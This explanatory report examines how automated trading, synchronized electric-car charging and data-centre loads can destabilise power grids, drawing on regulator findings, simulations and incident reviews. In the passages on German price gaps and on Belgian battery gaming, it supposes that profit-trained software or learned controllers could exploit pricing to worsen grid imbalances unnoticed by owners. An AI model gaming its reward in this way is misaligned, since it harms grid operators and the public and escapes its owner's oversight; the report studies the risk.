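Germany ran seriously short of electricity on 6, 12 and 25 June 2019, while power was being traded. Next Kraftwerke, a company that pools small power plants and sells their output, gave the most detailed figures in a commentary shortly afterwards. German grid operators had about 3,000 MW of reserves to cover a shortage and at times needed up to 6,000 MW. They bought electricity on the intraday market, cut supply to large industrial users who had agreed to this in advance, and asked other European countries for more. Next Kraftwerke was critical of the reserve market's pricing rules and wrote before the official findings came out, so its explanation of the shortages needs checking against those findings.

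Germany's energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, wrote in *New regulation for the calculation of the electricity imbalance price* (2020) that the grid stayed stable only because the German operators worked together and their European partners gave strong support. It also found that the usual causes, power station failures and changes in wind and sunshine, could not explain imbalances that large.

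Prices were much of the reason. A company that fails to deliver electricity it has sold pays the grid operator the imbalance price for the missing energy, so it can profit when the exchange price is higher. In an invented example, a trader sells 10 MWh on the exchange at €500 per MWh, delivers nothing, and pays the grid operator €300 per MWh. The trader keeps €2,000 and the grid is 10 MWh short. A rule was supposed to prevent this by keeping the imbalance price at or above the average intraday price for the hour. But companies also traded individual quarter-hours, whose prices could be well above the hourly average. Next Kraftwerke blamed a recent change in how operators chose and paid for reserves, which had made reserve energy cheaper and so widened the gap between the exchange price and the imbalance price.

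The Bundesnetzagentur investigated two kinds of misconduct. The first was failure to keep accounts properly balanced, which Bundesnetzagentur (2020) found at five companies: Centrica, Danske Commodities, Statkraft, Energie Vertrieb Deutschland and Optimax Energy. Among other things, it objected to forecasts that included electricity the companies did not have. The finding was equivalent to a warning.

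The second was market manipulation. Bundesnetzagentur's *Market manipulation in the wholesale energy market* (2020) describes how the regulator analysed more than 100 million pieces of trading and account data, identified 21 situations in which offers gave misleading signals about supply, and opened proceedings against three companies. It fined two of them, Energi Danmark €200,000 over eight situations and Optimax Energy €175,000 over seven, according to its *Fines for manipulation of wholesale energy market* (2021). Shortly before delivery, the two companies had offered power that they neither had nor intended to obtain. The fines were still open to appeal when the regulator announced them.

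The regulator found deliberate trading by companies, for which people were responsible, not an emergent failure among AI agents. The manipulation cases concerned companies that exploited the shortage, and they do not show that those companies caused all of it. But software instructed to maximise profit, with no rule against selling power it cannot deliver, would exploit the same gap between the two prices, and it could do so at many companies in the same quarter-hour.

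Help from abroad was the safeguard that worked, because other countries had power to spare. Such help would be less dependable if similar programs were exploiting similar price gaps in several countries at once. Germany's 2020 reform has since narrowed the price gap by tying the imbalance price mainly to trades in quarter-hour products and adding a margin that makes a deviation more expensive than buying the power.

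### Why helping can go too far

The Netherlands encourages companies to depart from their schedules when this helps the grid, a practice that Germany prohibited. The Dutch grid operator, TenneT, publishes the state of the grid and the imbalance price almost live. This approach, called passive balancing, saves money because companies correct part of the imbalance before the operator has to call on reserves.

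Automated trading can unbalance a grid when everyone responds to the same outdated information. A battery owner sees data showing a shortage two minutes ago and discharges, as do 50 others. If the first few responses were enough to end the shortage, the rest create a surplus. The owners see the surplus two minutes later and all switch to charging. Household devices that follow a shared tariff can also react all at once for the same reason.

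A toy model shows when this settles down and when it grows:

x(t) = D − k · x(t−1)

Here x(t) is the shortage in round t, D is the original disturbance, and k is the number of megawatts by which companies respond, in total, to each megawatt of shortage they saw in the previous round. A negative x is a surplus. With a disturbance of 100 MW and no response in the first round:

| Round | k = 0.5 | k = 1.5 |
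|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| 2 | 50 MW | −50 MW |
| 3 | 75 MW | 175 MW |
| 4 | 62.5 MW | −162.5 MW |

With k = 0.5, the shortage approaches 66.7 MW, which the operator's reserves have to cover. With k = 1.5, each swing is larger than the one before. Each round multiplies the shortage's distance from its resting point by −k, so the swings shrink if k is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

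No single company decides k. If ten companies each respond with only 0.15 MW per megawatt of shortage, any one of them alone helps the grid, but together they have a k of 1.5. This is a simple emergent failure, which testing the programs one at a time would not reveal. Real swings stop growing when the batteries reach their maximum power, but they can continue at that size.

Automated trading has unbalanced a power grid. In November 2024, the Dutch grid operator TenneT reported that large, fast responses to its live data were making the power it called from reserves oscillate by up to 1 GW (Lips and Lens, 2025, *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing*). TenneT called the oscillations "a risk to the system stability of the entire continent", since the Dutch grid shares its frequency with most of mainland Europe.

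In a March 2025 letter to the Dutch regulator, Netbeheer Nederland, the association of Dutch network operators, described a morning when the national imbalance swung by 1 GW between 8:00 and 10:00. During that time, four large sites switched rapidly on and off, so closely in step that the weather was unlikely to be the cause. The letter also reported that a measure of fluctuation within each quarter-hour had risen from about 40 MW in late 2023 to about 60 MW in the summer of 2024. The association wrote that in extreme cases the swings could put the grid into an emergency state, and it expected the problem to get worse as more batteries and flexible consumers connect.

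Passive balancing can also overload local equipment while it helps the national balance. Nguyen, Van Der Holst and colleagues (2025), in *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing*, report unexpected peaks at several Dutch substations in late 2023 and early 2024, some lasting for hours. They list simultaneous passive balancing as one of three possible causes. For example, when the country is short of electricity, electric cars that stop charging help the national balance. But if those cars are in an area already exporting more solar power than its connection can carry, stopping charging adds to the overload.

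### How often companies would overreact

Lips and Lens examined whether better implementation could remove the problem. They simulated a grid modelled on Germany's that loses a 200 MW power station. Two companies each have 150 MW of flexible equipment and must decide whether to respond. If only one responds, the shortage shrinks to 50 MW and that company gains g. If both respond, they turn the shortage into a 100 MW surplus and each loses l. A company that does not respond earns nothing.

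The best outcome is for exactly one company to respond, but they cannot agree on which. Suppose each responds with probability p. A company that responds gains g if the other does not and loses l if the other does, so responding earns g(1 − p) − lp on average. Neither company has a reason to change when this equals zero, which gives p = g/(g + l), and both respond with probability p². When the companies responded ten minutes after the outage with slow equipment under German pricing, p was 0.71, so both responded, and overreacted, about half the time. When they responded after one minute with fast equipment, p was 0.38 and they overreacted about 14% of the time. The gain was nearly the same in both cases, but the possible loss was four times as large at one minute, which made each company less likely to respond.

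Lips and Lens then let the companies learn from repeated play. When the companies chose with some randomness, average overreaction rates ranged from about 14% to 26%, depending on timing, equipment and price rules. When they always took the option that had worked best, the rate fell to 0.5% or less, because one company usually learned to respond and the other to stay out. That low rate is somewhat reassuring for programs that follow fixed rules, but thousands of programs may not divide up the work so neatly, especially as new ones keep arriving. Lips and Lens expect most of their findings to hold with more players, but they did not simulate this. They also measured only how often companies overreact, not how badly.

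Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic market model in *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*. They replayed Belgium's 2023 imbalances minute by minute and added simulated batteries that received the published price after a delay. The batteries followed a crude rule: discharge at full power above one price, charge at full power below another, and otherwise do nothing. Owners differed in how much risk they accepted, so the batteries did not all switch at the same price.

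With 200 MW of extra batteries, the operator's balancing costs were about 12.5% lower than with none. Beyond that the savings shrank, and from 450 MW upwards the costs were higher than without the extra batteries. The owners still made money at that point, so falling profits would not have stopped them from adding too many.

As more batteries joined, the minute-by-minute imbalance got worse, but the 15-minute average hardly changed because surpluses and shortages within each quarter-hour cancelled out. Companies' bills are based on that average, so they barely reflected the swings, even though the grid has to stay balanced throughout. The simulation left out reserve sharing with neighbouring countries, which would probably reduce the swings. It also assumed that batteries did not anticipate one another's actions, though Bruninx and colleagues suggest that better control methods could allow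 them to.

Better control can also let a battery profit by making an imbalance worse. *Gaming Strategies in European Imbalance Settlement Mechanisms* (Karimi Madahi, Bruninx and colleagues, 2025) used an optimiser to choose the most profitable minute-by-minute schedule for a 10 MW battery in Belgium and the Netherlands. In one Belgian quarter-hour with a small surplus, the battery helped absorb the surplus by charging in every minute except the seventh, when it discharged at full power. This made the surplus worse and forced the grid operator to use a more extreme reserve offer, which moved the price for the whole quarter-hour from about −€85 to −€351 per MWh. A negative price pays those who absorb power, so the battery earned more for all its charging.

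The paper puts the extra profit at €693, but it seems to count an average of 2.6 MW as 2.6 MWh. Over a quarter of an hour, 2.6 MW delivers 0.65 MWh, so the gain would be about €173. The optimiser was also given perfect knowledge of the future, which no trader has. Even so, the result is a warning about learned controllers, because the optimiser was set only to maximise profit, and in some minutes the most profitable action harmed the grid. Researchers already train battery controllers by reinforcement learning, and a controller trained on profit alone could learn such a strategy without its owner recognising it.

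### Evidence that passive balancing helps

Evidence from real markets is more reassuring than these simulations might suggest. Koch and Maskos studied German intraday trades in the last minutes before the market closed. Traders clearly reacted to the latest published imbalance, which reduced both the total imbalance and the size of the largest imbalances by up to about 5%. This upper limit assumes that every late trade changed physical output.

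They also searched for overshoots, in which the German imbalance passed a threshold in one direction and then in the other within two hours. At a threshold of 1,000 MW, they found 166 cases in 2012 and 15 in 2017. At 2,000 MW, they found none between 2012 and September 2018. Doubling the volume of late trades in their calculation still produced no such case. However, the calculation ignored how traders would react to the new imbalance, and that reaction is the feedback that makes the toy model unstable.

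The period Koch and Maskos studied ended nine months before the crisis of June 2019. They stopped there because Germany changed how it accepted reserve offers in October 2018, which had a large effect on imbalance prices. German data came out on average almost 11 minutes after the end of each quarter-hour, and they recommended publishing it faster, as the Netherlands and Belgium did. That advice looks riskier after the Dutch swings of 2024 than it did in 2020.

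These results are consistent if the outcome depends on the total volume and speed of the response. A modest response reduces imbalances, as it did in Germany and in the Belgian simulation up to 200 MW, but a large and fast one overshoots. Passive balancing is therefore most likely to become dangerous after years of good results, as companies add more batteries.

### Everyone changes on the hour

Companies can also herd without responding to a price, because their contracts change at the same times. Demand changes smoothly, but power stations that follow hourly contracts change their output in steps. Suppose demand rises steadily from 40 GW to 44 GW between 6:00 and 7:00. A company that buys the hourly average of 42 GW has 2 GW too much at the start and 2 GW too little at the end. When the next hour's contracts begin, the shortage abruptly turns into a surplus. With quarter-hour contracts,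 the largest gap in this example falls to 0.5 GW.

German experience matches the arithmetic. Koch and Maskos attribute much of the fall in overshoots after 2012 to quarter-hourly trading. Before that, operators routinely had to call on reserves in both directions within the same hour, especially in the morning and evening, when demand and solar output change quickly. The *Report on Deterministic Frequency* by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, considers several remedies for the frequency swings caused by these timetables, including 15-minute trading, gradual changes between schedules, limits on how fast particular plants may change their output, and extra reserves.

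Operators can prepare for the swings because they are predictable, but the swings still leave less margin for anything else that goes wrong at the same time. A program that starts a large job at exactly 7:00, only because its author chose a round number, adds to the existing disturbance.

### What limits trading programs

Cut-off times give grid operators a settled plan. In the period that Koch and Maskos studied, nationwide intraday trading in Germany closed 30 minutes before delivery, and trading within one grid operator's area closed five minutes before. Dutch reserve offers become binding two quarter-hours ahead, according to TenneT. These deadlines stop late deals but not passive balancing, because a battery can respond in the middle of the quarter-hour without making a deal.

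Ramp limits restrict how quickly each unit can change its output. Netbeheer Nederland proposed a limit of 20% of capacity per minute for units responding to the live data, or 100 MW per minute for units above 500 MW. Units that cannot be slowed down would have to stop responding. A battery that could go from zero to full power in seconds would then take five minutes, giving the operator's slower reserves time to adjust. Lips and Lens found that slower equipment makes overreactions slightly more frequent but gentler, and on balance they considered the limit good for stability. However, it doesn't cap the combined change, so a hundred 50 MW batteries could all comply and still change their total output by 1 GW in a minute.

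In December 2024, TenneT also increased the delay in its live data from two minutes to five, a temporary measure meant to make companies less sure that a response would pay. In the toy model, this helps only if companies respond less, which lowers k. If they respond just as strongly to older data, each swing lasts longer. Lips and Lens think the delay could even backfire by pushing responses later into the quarter-hour, when companies in their model were more likely to overreact. Battery owners and energy companies objected to both measures. Netbeheer Nederland rejected the more drastic option of ending publication, because TenneT would then have to buy more reserves.

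Price rules can discourage overshooting more directly. If TenneT has had to activate Dutch reserves in both directions during a quarter-hour, it can switch to dual pricing, which makes deviating in either direction unattractive. Price caps do less to discourage overshooting. Germany capped its imbalance price at that of the most expensive reserve in use, which prevented absurd bills when the average imbalance was close to zero. But a battery that switches fully on at €200 per MWh behaves the same at €2,000, so a high cap does not restrain it. Capping only the imbalance price can even recreate the incentive of June 2019 if the exchange price can rise above the cap.

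The German fines were based on REMIT, the EU's regulation on energy market integrity, which prohibits misleading offers whether a person or a program places them. A 2024 amendment requires companies that trade by algorithm to tell regulators that they do so, keep their systems resilient, set trading limits and prevent erroneous orders. These controls would help against a program that sends a thousand orders by mistake, but they would do little about ten programs that each work as intended and have a combined k of 1.5. Each company has to control only its own system and cannot see how strongly the others will respond.

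## Can electric cars and smart appliances following the same signal destabilise a grid?

Cars and appliances that follow the same signal can overload local networks, and a large enough group of them could change demand faster than a grid operator can respond. Simulations differ on whether this could black out a whole grid, and the most detailed ones find the least risk. The Dutch batteries overshot because they were responding to a live price, but household devices can all switch on at once in response to a much simpler signal, such as a tariff that becomes cheaper at the same time every night. Nearly all the evidence concerns ordinary scheduling software, not AI agents.

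### Diversity of demand

A British home's main fuse may let it draw up to 23 kW, but engineers historically designed local networks for about 2 kW per home, according to *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022), a study for National Grid ESO, which then operated Britain's grid. They would therefore plan for about 200 kW at a substation serving 100 homes, although those homes could in theory draw 2,300 kW at once. This works because people cook, shower and do laundry at different times, which engineers call diversity of demand.

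Electric cars make the assumption less safe because a typical home charger draws 7 kW, often for hours. Even so, owners who plug in when they get home still charge at fairly varied times. National Grid ESO's follow-up report, *Resilient Electric Vehicle Charging* (2022), used forecasts in which Britain's electric cars in the late 2030s would draw over 200 GW if they all charged at once, about three times the capacity of the transmission network. Only about one in eight would be charging at the evening peak, drawing 25 GW at most.

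Smart charging can destroy this diversity. A smart charger delays charging until electricity is cheap, so thousands of chargers on the same tariff are all set to start at the same moment. The internet usually keeps their clocks accurate to within a second, whereas timers that people set by hand can be several minutes out.

### A million cars starting together

If a million cars start charging at 7 kW at the same instant, demand jumps by 7 GW. If each charger waits a random time of up to 10 minutes, demand rises by 700 MW a minute instead. With a delay of up to 30 minutes, it rises by about 233 MW a minute.

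Britain holds enough fast reserve to cover the largest single loss it expects. For comparison, each of the two reactors at Hinkley Point C will produce 1.6 GW, less than a quarter of the 7 GW jump. In the earlier example of a grid that stores 120 gigawatt-seconds of rotational energy, frequency would initially fall at about 1.46 Hz per second after the jump. Relays on many small British generators disconnect them if the rate stays above 1 Hz per second for half a second, so the jump could also remove some of the supply.

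The slower versions are easier to judge against changes that British operators have already handled, as National Grid ESO describes them:

| Change in Britain | Total size | Fastest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three power links to neighbouring grids changing their flow together | about 2,050 MW | 275 MW a minute |
| Weekday morning rise in demand | about 15,000 MW | about 167 MW a minute |
| A million cars, 10-minute random delay | 7,000 MW | 700 MW a minute |
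| A million cars, 30-minute random delay | 7,000 MW | 233 MW a minute |

The change in the three links pushed the frequency just outside its operational limits. With a 30-minute delay, the cars' demand would rise slightly more slowly than the links changed, but it would keep rising until the total increase was more than three times as large as that change. Operators could prepare for a nightly charging rush as they do for the morning rise in demand, so an unexpected rush is much more dangerous than a regular one of the same size.

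For a million cars to start charging at once, the fleet would also have to be well over a million. The average British electric car uses about 2,500 kWh a year, which takes roughly an hour of charging a day, and many owners don't plug in every night.

### What a shared tariff does to a street

The best field evidence on herding comes from *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs* (Samende, Akshaya and colleagues, 2025), a study of 96 UK households with electric cars. The aggregator ev.energy scheduled each car to charge during its owner's cheap-rate hours, typically 23:30 to 05:30, without any information about the load on the local network.

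Samende and colleagues then fed the charging data into simulations of two local networks, one with 120 homes and the other with 205. They gave between 10% and 80% of the homes an electric car, tried two transformer sizes on each network, and placed the cars near the transformer, far from it or at random.

With few electric cars, charging spread across the night and had little effect. Once 20% of homes had an electric car, a distinct new peak in demand appeared at around 01:00. Between 20% and 30%, this peak was about as high as the evening peak, and above 30% it was consistently higher. At its largest, it was 2.4 to 4 times the evening peak, depending on the network. The voltage also dipped at night and became less even across the three phases of the supply.

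The charging behaviour was real, but the overloaded networks were simulated, despite the paper's subtitle, *A Real-Life Demonstration*. The threshold was 30% in all 12 combinations of network, transformer and car placement, which Samende and colleagues take as a sign that the effect is predictable. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a bigger transformer or a different location does not change when a car charges. A single aggregator also scheduled every car. Several competing aggregators might spread the charging more widely, though they would still aim for the same cheap hours.

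Overloading a street's transformer and destabilising the grid are separate problems. A transformer overheats when too much power passes through it for too long, and if it fails, only its street loses electricity. Grid frequency, by contrast, depends on the total change in demand across the country.

Cars charging at the same time can therefore strain the national grid without overloading local transformers, or the reverse. If a million cars spread evenly over Britain's roughly 28 million homes started charging together, each 100-home substation would supply fewer than four of them, adding about 25 kW to its load. Few transformers would be overloaded, but national demand would suddenly rise by 7 GW. If 30 cars charged together on one street, they would add 210 kW, more than the whole design load of a 100-home substation, with no visible effect on the national frequency.

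### Warnings from the British study

National Grid ESO commissioned its two reports from Sygensys, a start-up that was developing its own charging technology and so had a commercial interest in the problem. The first report came out of brainstorming sessions with industry experts. It is more useful as a list of ways things could go wrong than as an estimate of how likely they are.

Electricity demand can jump when prices change. British electricity is traded in half-hour periods, and many tariffs change on the half-hour. On 2 December 2021, the grid's frequency showed small disturbances at midnight and again at 00:30, when a popular tariff for electric cars became cheap. National Grid ESO said that the timing did not prove the cause and that such effects were still manageable. But if 20 GW of charging in the 2030s were set to start in the same cheap period, demand would rise by 2 GW a minute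 for ten minutes, even with a random delay of up to ten minutes on every charger.

Rules meant to protect the grid can also synchronise devices. Britain's charging regulations define peak hours on weekdays as 8:00 to 11:00 and 16:00 to 22:00. National Grid ESO expects these fixed hours to make demand jump or rise steeply at 11:00 and 22:00.

The study also warns about long chains of software from different vendors. Charging one car can depend on the car, the charger, a home energy manager, an aggregator, a cloud provider and a broadband connection. A few early users reported failures in their homes caused by two of these programs interacting. The aggregator started charging the car, the home system stopped it to avoid overloading the house, and the cycle repeated.

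When Sygensys tested one combination of charging equipment, a tenth-of-a-second interruption stopped charging until somebody reset the charger by hand, and communications took nearly three minutes to recover after a power cut. Other combinations could behave very differently, so it is hard to predict what millions of mixed devices would do after a disturbance.

The most worrying failure may be a loss of contact between chargers and the aggregator, the company that controls them. Chargers that lose contact generally start charging at once, because their designers want the car to be ready. If a large aggregator's system failed at 18:00, cars that were due to charge overnight could all start during the evening peak. National Grid ESO calls such events "digital contingencies". It recommends that the standards for secure grid operation, which cover faults such as the loss of a generator, also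 consider the failure of an internet provider or an aggregator.

Car chargers can also make a voltage drop worse. An old-fashioned electric heater draws less power when the voltage falls, which eases the strain on the grid. A typical car charger takes more current to keep its power constant, which can pull the voltage down further. Cars that can feed electricity back into the grid could double the size of a jump in net demand, because a 7 kW car that switches from charging to discharging changes the balance between supply and demand by 14 kW.

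Smart charging is worth keeping despite these risks. Cars that charge as soon as people get home add to the evening peak, when electricity is usually most expensive. National Grid ESO conservatively estimated that smart charging would save Britain around £400 million a year by 2030. The UK government estimates that drivers who charge at home typically save around £330, which gives owners a strong reason to take part.

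### Forecasting and flattening the response

A grid can handle many more cars on shared tariffs if its operator expects them to react and each car spreads out its charging. Lavin and Hale (2026), in *How Improved Forecasting Can Increase the Bulk Power System Value*, tested both measures for the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory. They simulated New England's power system in 2038 with 5.3 million electric cars, 45% of the region's cars and other light vehicles. Some cars responded to hourly prices and others to a simple tariff with cheap and expensive periods. In a third arrangement, an aggregator controlled charging directly.

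The effect on costs depended on how well the operator forecast charging. In one case, 14% of all light vehicles followed hourly prices and could shift their charging across the week. These cars raised the cost of running the system by $96 per participating car per year when the operator scheduled power stations without anticipating the shifts, but saved about $62 each when the operator forecast their behaviour perfectly.

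However, forecasting does not remove the jumps. With 27% of vehicles following hourly prices, the steepest rise in demand within an hour went from 3.9 GW to about 13 GW, on a system that peaked at 31.7 GW. The simulated grid handled this, mostly by increasing output from gas power stations, but a grid with less flexible supply might not.

Flattening each car's charging over the cheap hours reduces the jump in demand. Suppose a car needs 6 kWh and has four equally cheap hours in which to charge. An ordinary charger might draw all 6 kWh in the first hour, whereas a flattened schedule draws 1.5 kW for all four hours. When cars on the simple tariff followed flattened schedules, the steepest rise in demand was smaller than with unmanaged charging in all but one of the scenarios.

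The flattened tariff also saved almost as much as direct control in some cases. With 45% of vehicles taking part and each shifting its charging only within a single stop, direct control saved $23 per car per year and the tariff saved $20. When that many cars could shift their charging across a whole week, direct control saved about $35 and the tariff about $11.

Perfect forecasts are a best case, although grid operators already predict the next day's demand to within a few per cent. The simulation measured running costs and hour-to-hour changes, so it provides little evidence about whether a grid would survive the first ten seconds of a sudden jump in demand. It also left out local networks.

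### How large a sudden change could a grid absorb?

Research on hacked appliances gives some idea of what a grid can withstand, since a software fault could change demand just as suddenly. *BlackIoT* (2018) predicted local power cuts and, in the worst cases, large-scale blackouts. *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) replied with a more realistic model of the grid's protective equipment. *Electric Vehicle Infrastructure Consequence Assessment* (Maloney, Pratt and colleagues, 2023) simulated western North America's grid for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, using a model that grid companies use for planning.

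The models differ greatly in detail, which the table gives as the number of nodes, the points where power lines and equipment meet:

| Study | Sudden change | Grid model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BlackIoT* | 30% more demand | Western US, at most 9 nodes | All generators disconnect |
| *BlackIoT* | 1% more demand | Poland, about 3,100 nodes | 263 lines fail, affecting 86% of demand |
| Huang and colleagues | Over 8 million air conditioners | A North American region, over 5,000 nodes | The grid may split into islands and cut off some customers, but a total blackout is very unlikely |
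| Maloney and colleagues | Loss of 8,600 MW of car charging | Western North America, over 20,000 nodes | About 30 MW of generation and 466 MW of other demand disconnect, with no cascade |

The dispute is mainly about whether the grid's defences act in time. Huang and colleagues argue that the earlier work simulated frequency and overloaded lines separately, on different grids, and left out important protections. In their model, automatic load shedding cuts off some customers before the generators disconnect. Relays also take time to trip an overloaded line, whereas some earlier models removed it immediately. When they repeated the earlier attacks on their own simulated grid, none caused a blackout.

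The reply is convincing on the main point, because a model without protective equipment will exaggerate how far a failure spreads. But protection worked in these simulations partly by cutting off people's power, and a grid that has split into islands is more vulnerable to the next fault. The result also depends on relays and load shedding working as designed.

Maloney and colleagues found no cascade when they simulated a sudden loss of demand. In a separate test, 500 MW of load repeatedly rose and fell. This made power flows between Oregon and California swing, in some runs by more than 500 MW, but again there was no cascade. Neither test covers a sudden rise of several gigawatts, which a cheap tariff would cause at its start. A rise is harder to handle than a loss because generators need spare capacity to meet it. The simulation of lost demand also covered only ten seconds and ignored the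 heat limits of power lines. The western grid's peak demand is roughly three times Britain's, so the same number of megawatts would disturb Britain's grid much more.

The likelihood of such an event remains uncertain. Route Fifty (2019) reported that an official at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (now the National Laboratory of the Rockies) thought deliberate attacks of this kind unlikely, but possibly more likely in future. A false signal might have the same effect without anyone hacking a device. In the research by Raman and others, misinformation about energy use had to persuade people, but a false price sent to automatic chargers would not.

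### Remedies and their costs

The cheapest remedy is a random delay. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require British charge points to wait a random time, up to ten minutes by default, before they start charging or change their power. A remote command can change this maximum, and charge points must support delays of up to 30 minutes. Guidance from OPSS, the product safety office that enforces the rule, still referred to the 2021 regulations in June 2026.

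A ten-minute delay leaves a car at most about 1.2 kWh behind on charge at any moment. But owners can cancel the delay, and it does not apply to cars that control their own charging times. It also does little to relieve an overloaded transformer, because all the cars still end up charging at the same time.

Staggered prices reduce the overlap. If a supplier divided a million cars into ten groups and started their cheap periods half an hour apart, each group would add 700 MW, or 70 MW a minute with the ten-minute delay. The last group would start four and a half hours after the first, so some customers would get less convenient hours. Cars that needed a long charge would still overlap with later groups.

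Flattening demand lowers the peak further. If a million cars each needed 7 kWh, spreading their charging evenly over a six-hour cheap period would reduce their draw from 7 GW to about 1.2 GW. The cars could charge slowly or take turns, but a car might not be ready if its owner left early, so the software has to know the departure time.

Grid operators can also run the grid with a larger safety margin. Route Fifty describes algorithms that do this. In tests on a standard model of New England's grid, they made it more robust to a sudden 9% rise in demand but raised operating costs by about 6%. Customers would pay that extra cost all the time, even if no such surge ever happened.

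A charger can help protect the local network without any communications by measuring the voltage at its own connection and drawing less power when it falls. Cars at the far end of a line would have their charging slowed most often, because voltage is usually lowest there. A charger can also respond to frequency, which reflects the state of the whole grid, but the response has to be gradual. National Grid ESO warns that a crude reading of one planned rule would make all chargers stop at 49.5 Hz and all cars capable of supplying power start doing so at 49.0 Hz. That could create two jumps of more than 10 GW each.

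Central coordination is the most precise remedy, because a coordinator can account for both national supply and the load on each street. Samende and colleagues propose that the local network company give each aggregator a range of demand to stay within and pay it for spreading out its charging, but they report no results showing that this prevents overloads. Central coordination would also cost more than a tariff. Lavin and Hale cite a programme in Baltimore expected to cost around $50 per additional car per year, which is more than direct control saves in many of their scenarios. Savings on local networks, which they did not count, might justify the difference.

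The coordinator is also a shared point of failure. If one company controls a million charging cars, a bad update could start or stop them all, and an outage could make them revert to immediate charging. It is much safer for the grid if a charger that loses contact keeps to its last schedule, or waits for a random part of the night, than if it starts immediately. Britain plans to license companies that control chargers and heat pumps, partly to protect grid stability. The regulations are expected to take effect by March 2027, according to Ofgem's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* consultation.

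## Can the data centres that run AI disturb the grid?

Data centres have already disturbed the grid. On 22 July 2026, a short circuit on one power line caused data centres in northern Virginia to cut their power use by about 3,800 MW in little more than a minute. The grid coped with the drop, and AI agents were not involved.

The effect was large because so many data centres are close together. Those in Loudoun County, Virginia, draw up to about 4,250 MW, according to preliminary findings by the local utility, Dominion Energy, published with Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026). That is as much power as about 600,000 electric cars draw when charging at 7 kW each.

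A program that starts or pauses a large job in a data centre affects the grid even if it controls no machinery, because processors draw more power when they work harder. The building's protective equipment can also disconnect it from the grid in a fraction of a second, whatever the computers are doing.

### How a voltage dip can remove a gigawatt

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's main grids. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains how data centres leave the grid together:

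1. A short circuit on a power line makes the voltage dip across the surrounding area until circuit breakers isolate the line, usually within a tenth of a second.
2. In each data centre, an uninterruptible power supply switches the computers to batteries or a flywheel.
3. The voltage recovers. Battery systems usually return to the grid quickly, but flywheel systems start a diesel engine and typically stay on it until staff switch them back by hand.
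4. Some data centres also count the dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, they move to backup power and stay there until someone reconnects them.
5. Power stations are now producing electricity for demand that has gone, so the frequency rises. The voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines.

Circuit breakers can cause repeated voltage dips. Many short circuits are brief, so a breaker that has disconnected a line automatically reconnects it. If the short circuit is still there, the voltage dips again.

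On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a power line in Virginia. Breakers at both ends of the line repeatedly attempted to reconnect it, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds. At the third dip, about 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of data-centre load disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of load. The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, and operators had to disconnect equipment that was supporting the voltage.

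The breakers and the data centres' backup systems worked as designed, so this was an emergent failure, though it involved simple automatic controls. Shalin Savalia, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that companies made such failures more likely by copying the same designs from one campus to the next. In his view, no individual setting was wrong, but thousands of near-identical devices were not coordinated with each other.

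The loss in July 2026 was two and a half times as large, at an estimated 3,800 MW. An overheated fitting failed on a line, apparently because of badly tightened bolts. About 2,970 MW of data-centre load disconnected first. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. (These preliminary figures add up to slightly more than the estimated total.) The second wave is more worrying because the first caused it.

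PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, reported no significant effect on reliability. It cut generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. The data centres returned within half an hour, or about 127 MW a minute if they came back evenly. A sudden return could have caused a second disturbance in the opposite direction.

The frequency peaked at only 60.092 Hz because the eastern US grid is so large. If the rise stayed proportional to the lost load, reaching 61.2 Hz would take a loss of about 50 GW, more than the roughly 42 GW of data-centre load already active (Brinckman, 2026, *NERC Computational Load Standards*). This is a crude extrapolation, and local voltage could become dangerous after a much smaller loss. Smaller grids also have less margin. On the 50 Hz grid in the earlier example, a sudden loss of 3.8 GW would start the frequency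 rising at about 0.79 Hz per second.

### Rhythmic demand from AI training

Training a large AI model can disturb a grid without any fault on a power line. Thousands of processors draw high power while they work through a batch of data, then less while they wait to exchange results. Because they do this in step, the whole site's demand rises and falls. Meta reported in 2024 that these swings could reach tens of megawatts at a data centre training its Llama 3 models.

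A swing of that size matters most if it matches a natural rhythm of the grid. Generators in distant regions tend to swing against each other, typically once every one to ten seconds, and regular pushes at the same rhythm build the movement up, as with a child on a swing. In the simplest model, the effect of a perfectly timed push, relative to a steady push of the same strength, is:

amplification = 1 / (2ζ)

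The damping ratio, ζ, measures how quickly the swing would die away by itself. If ζ is 0.05, the amplification is 10, so demand that varied by 50 MW either side of its average could move the generators as far as a steady push of 500 MW. But if the demand cycled 20% faster than the grid's natural rhythm, the amplification would fall to about 2.2. Separate training jobs run at different speeds, so their swings in demand partly cancel out. This makes one very large job a greater concern than many small ones.

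Oscillations like this can travel far. In January 2019, a faulty instrument made the output of a gas-fired power station in Florida swing by about 200 MW every four seconds for 18 minutes, and power flows in New England swung by about 50 MW as a result. A data centre whose demand varied in the same way would affect the grid similarly. In the western US simulation described earlier, 500 MW of rhythmic load caused large swings between Oregon and California but no cascade.

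The evidence that AI training has disturbed a real grid is thin. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) mentions "significant oscillations" as one reason for its May alert, but does not give their size or location, or the type of computing involved.

Owners can reduce the swings by adding batteries, using processors that change power gradually, or running unneeded calculations during the pauses. The last option needs no new equipment but wastes electricity.

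### The alert of May 2026

Data centres in Dominion's area dropped another 1,500 MW or so in February 2025, and NERC (2026) reviewed similar behaviour at cryptocurrency mines. NERC responded to this series of load losses on 4 May 2026 with a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. It was only the third in NERC's 58-year history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026).

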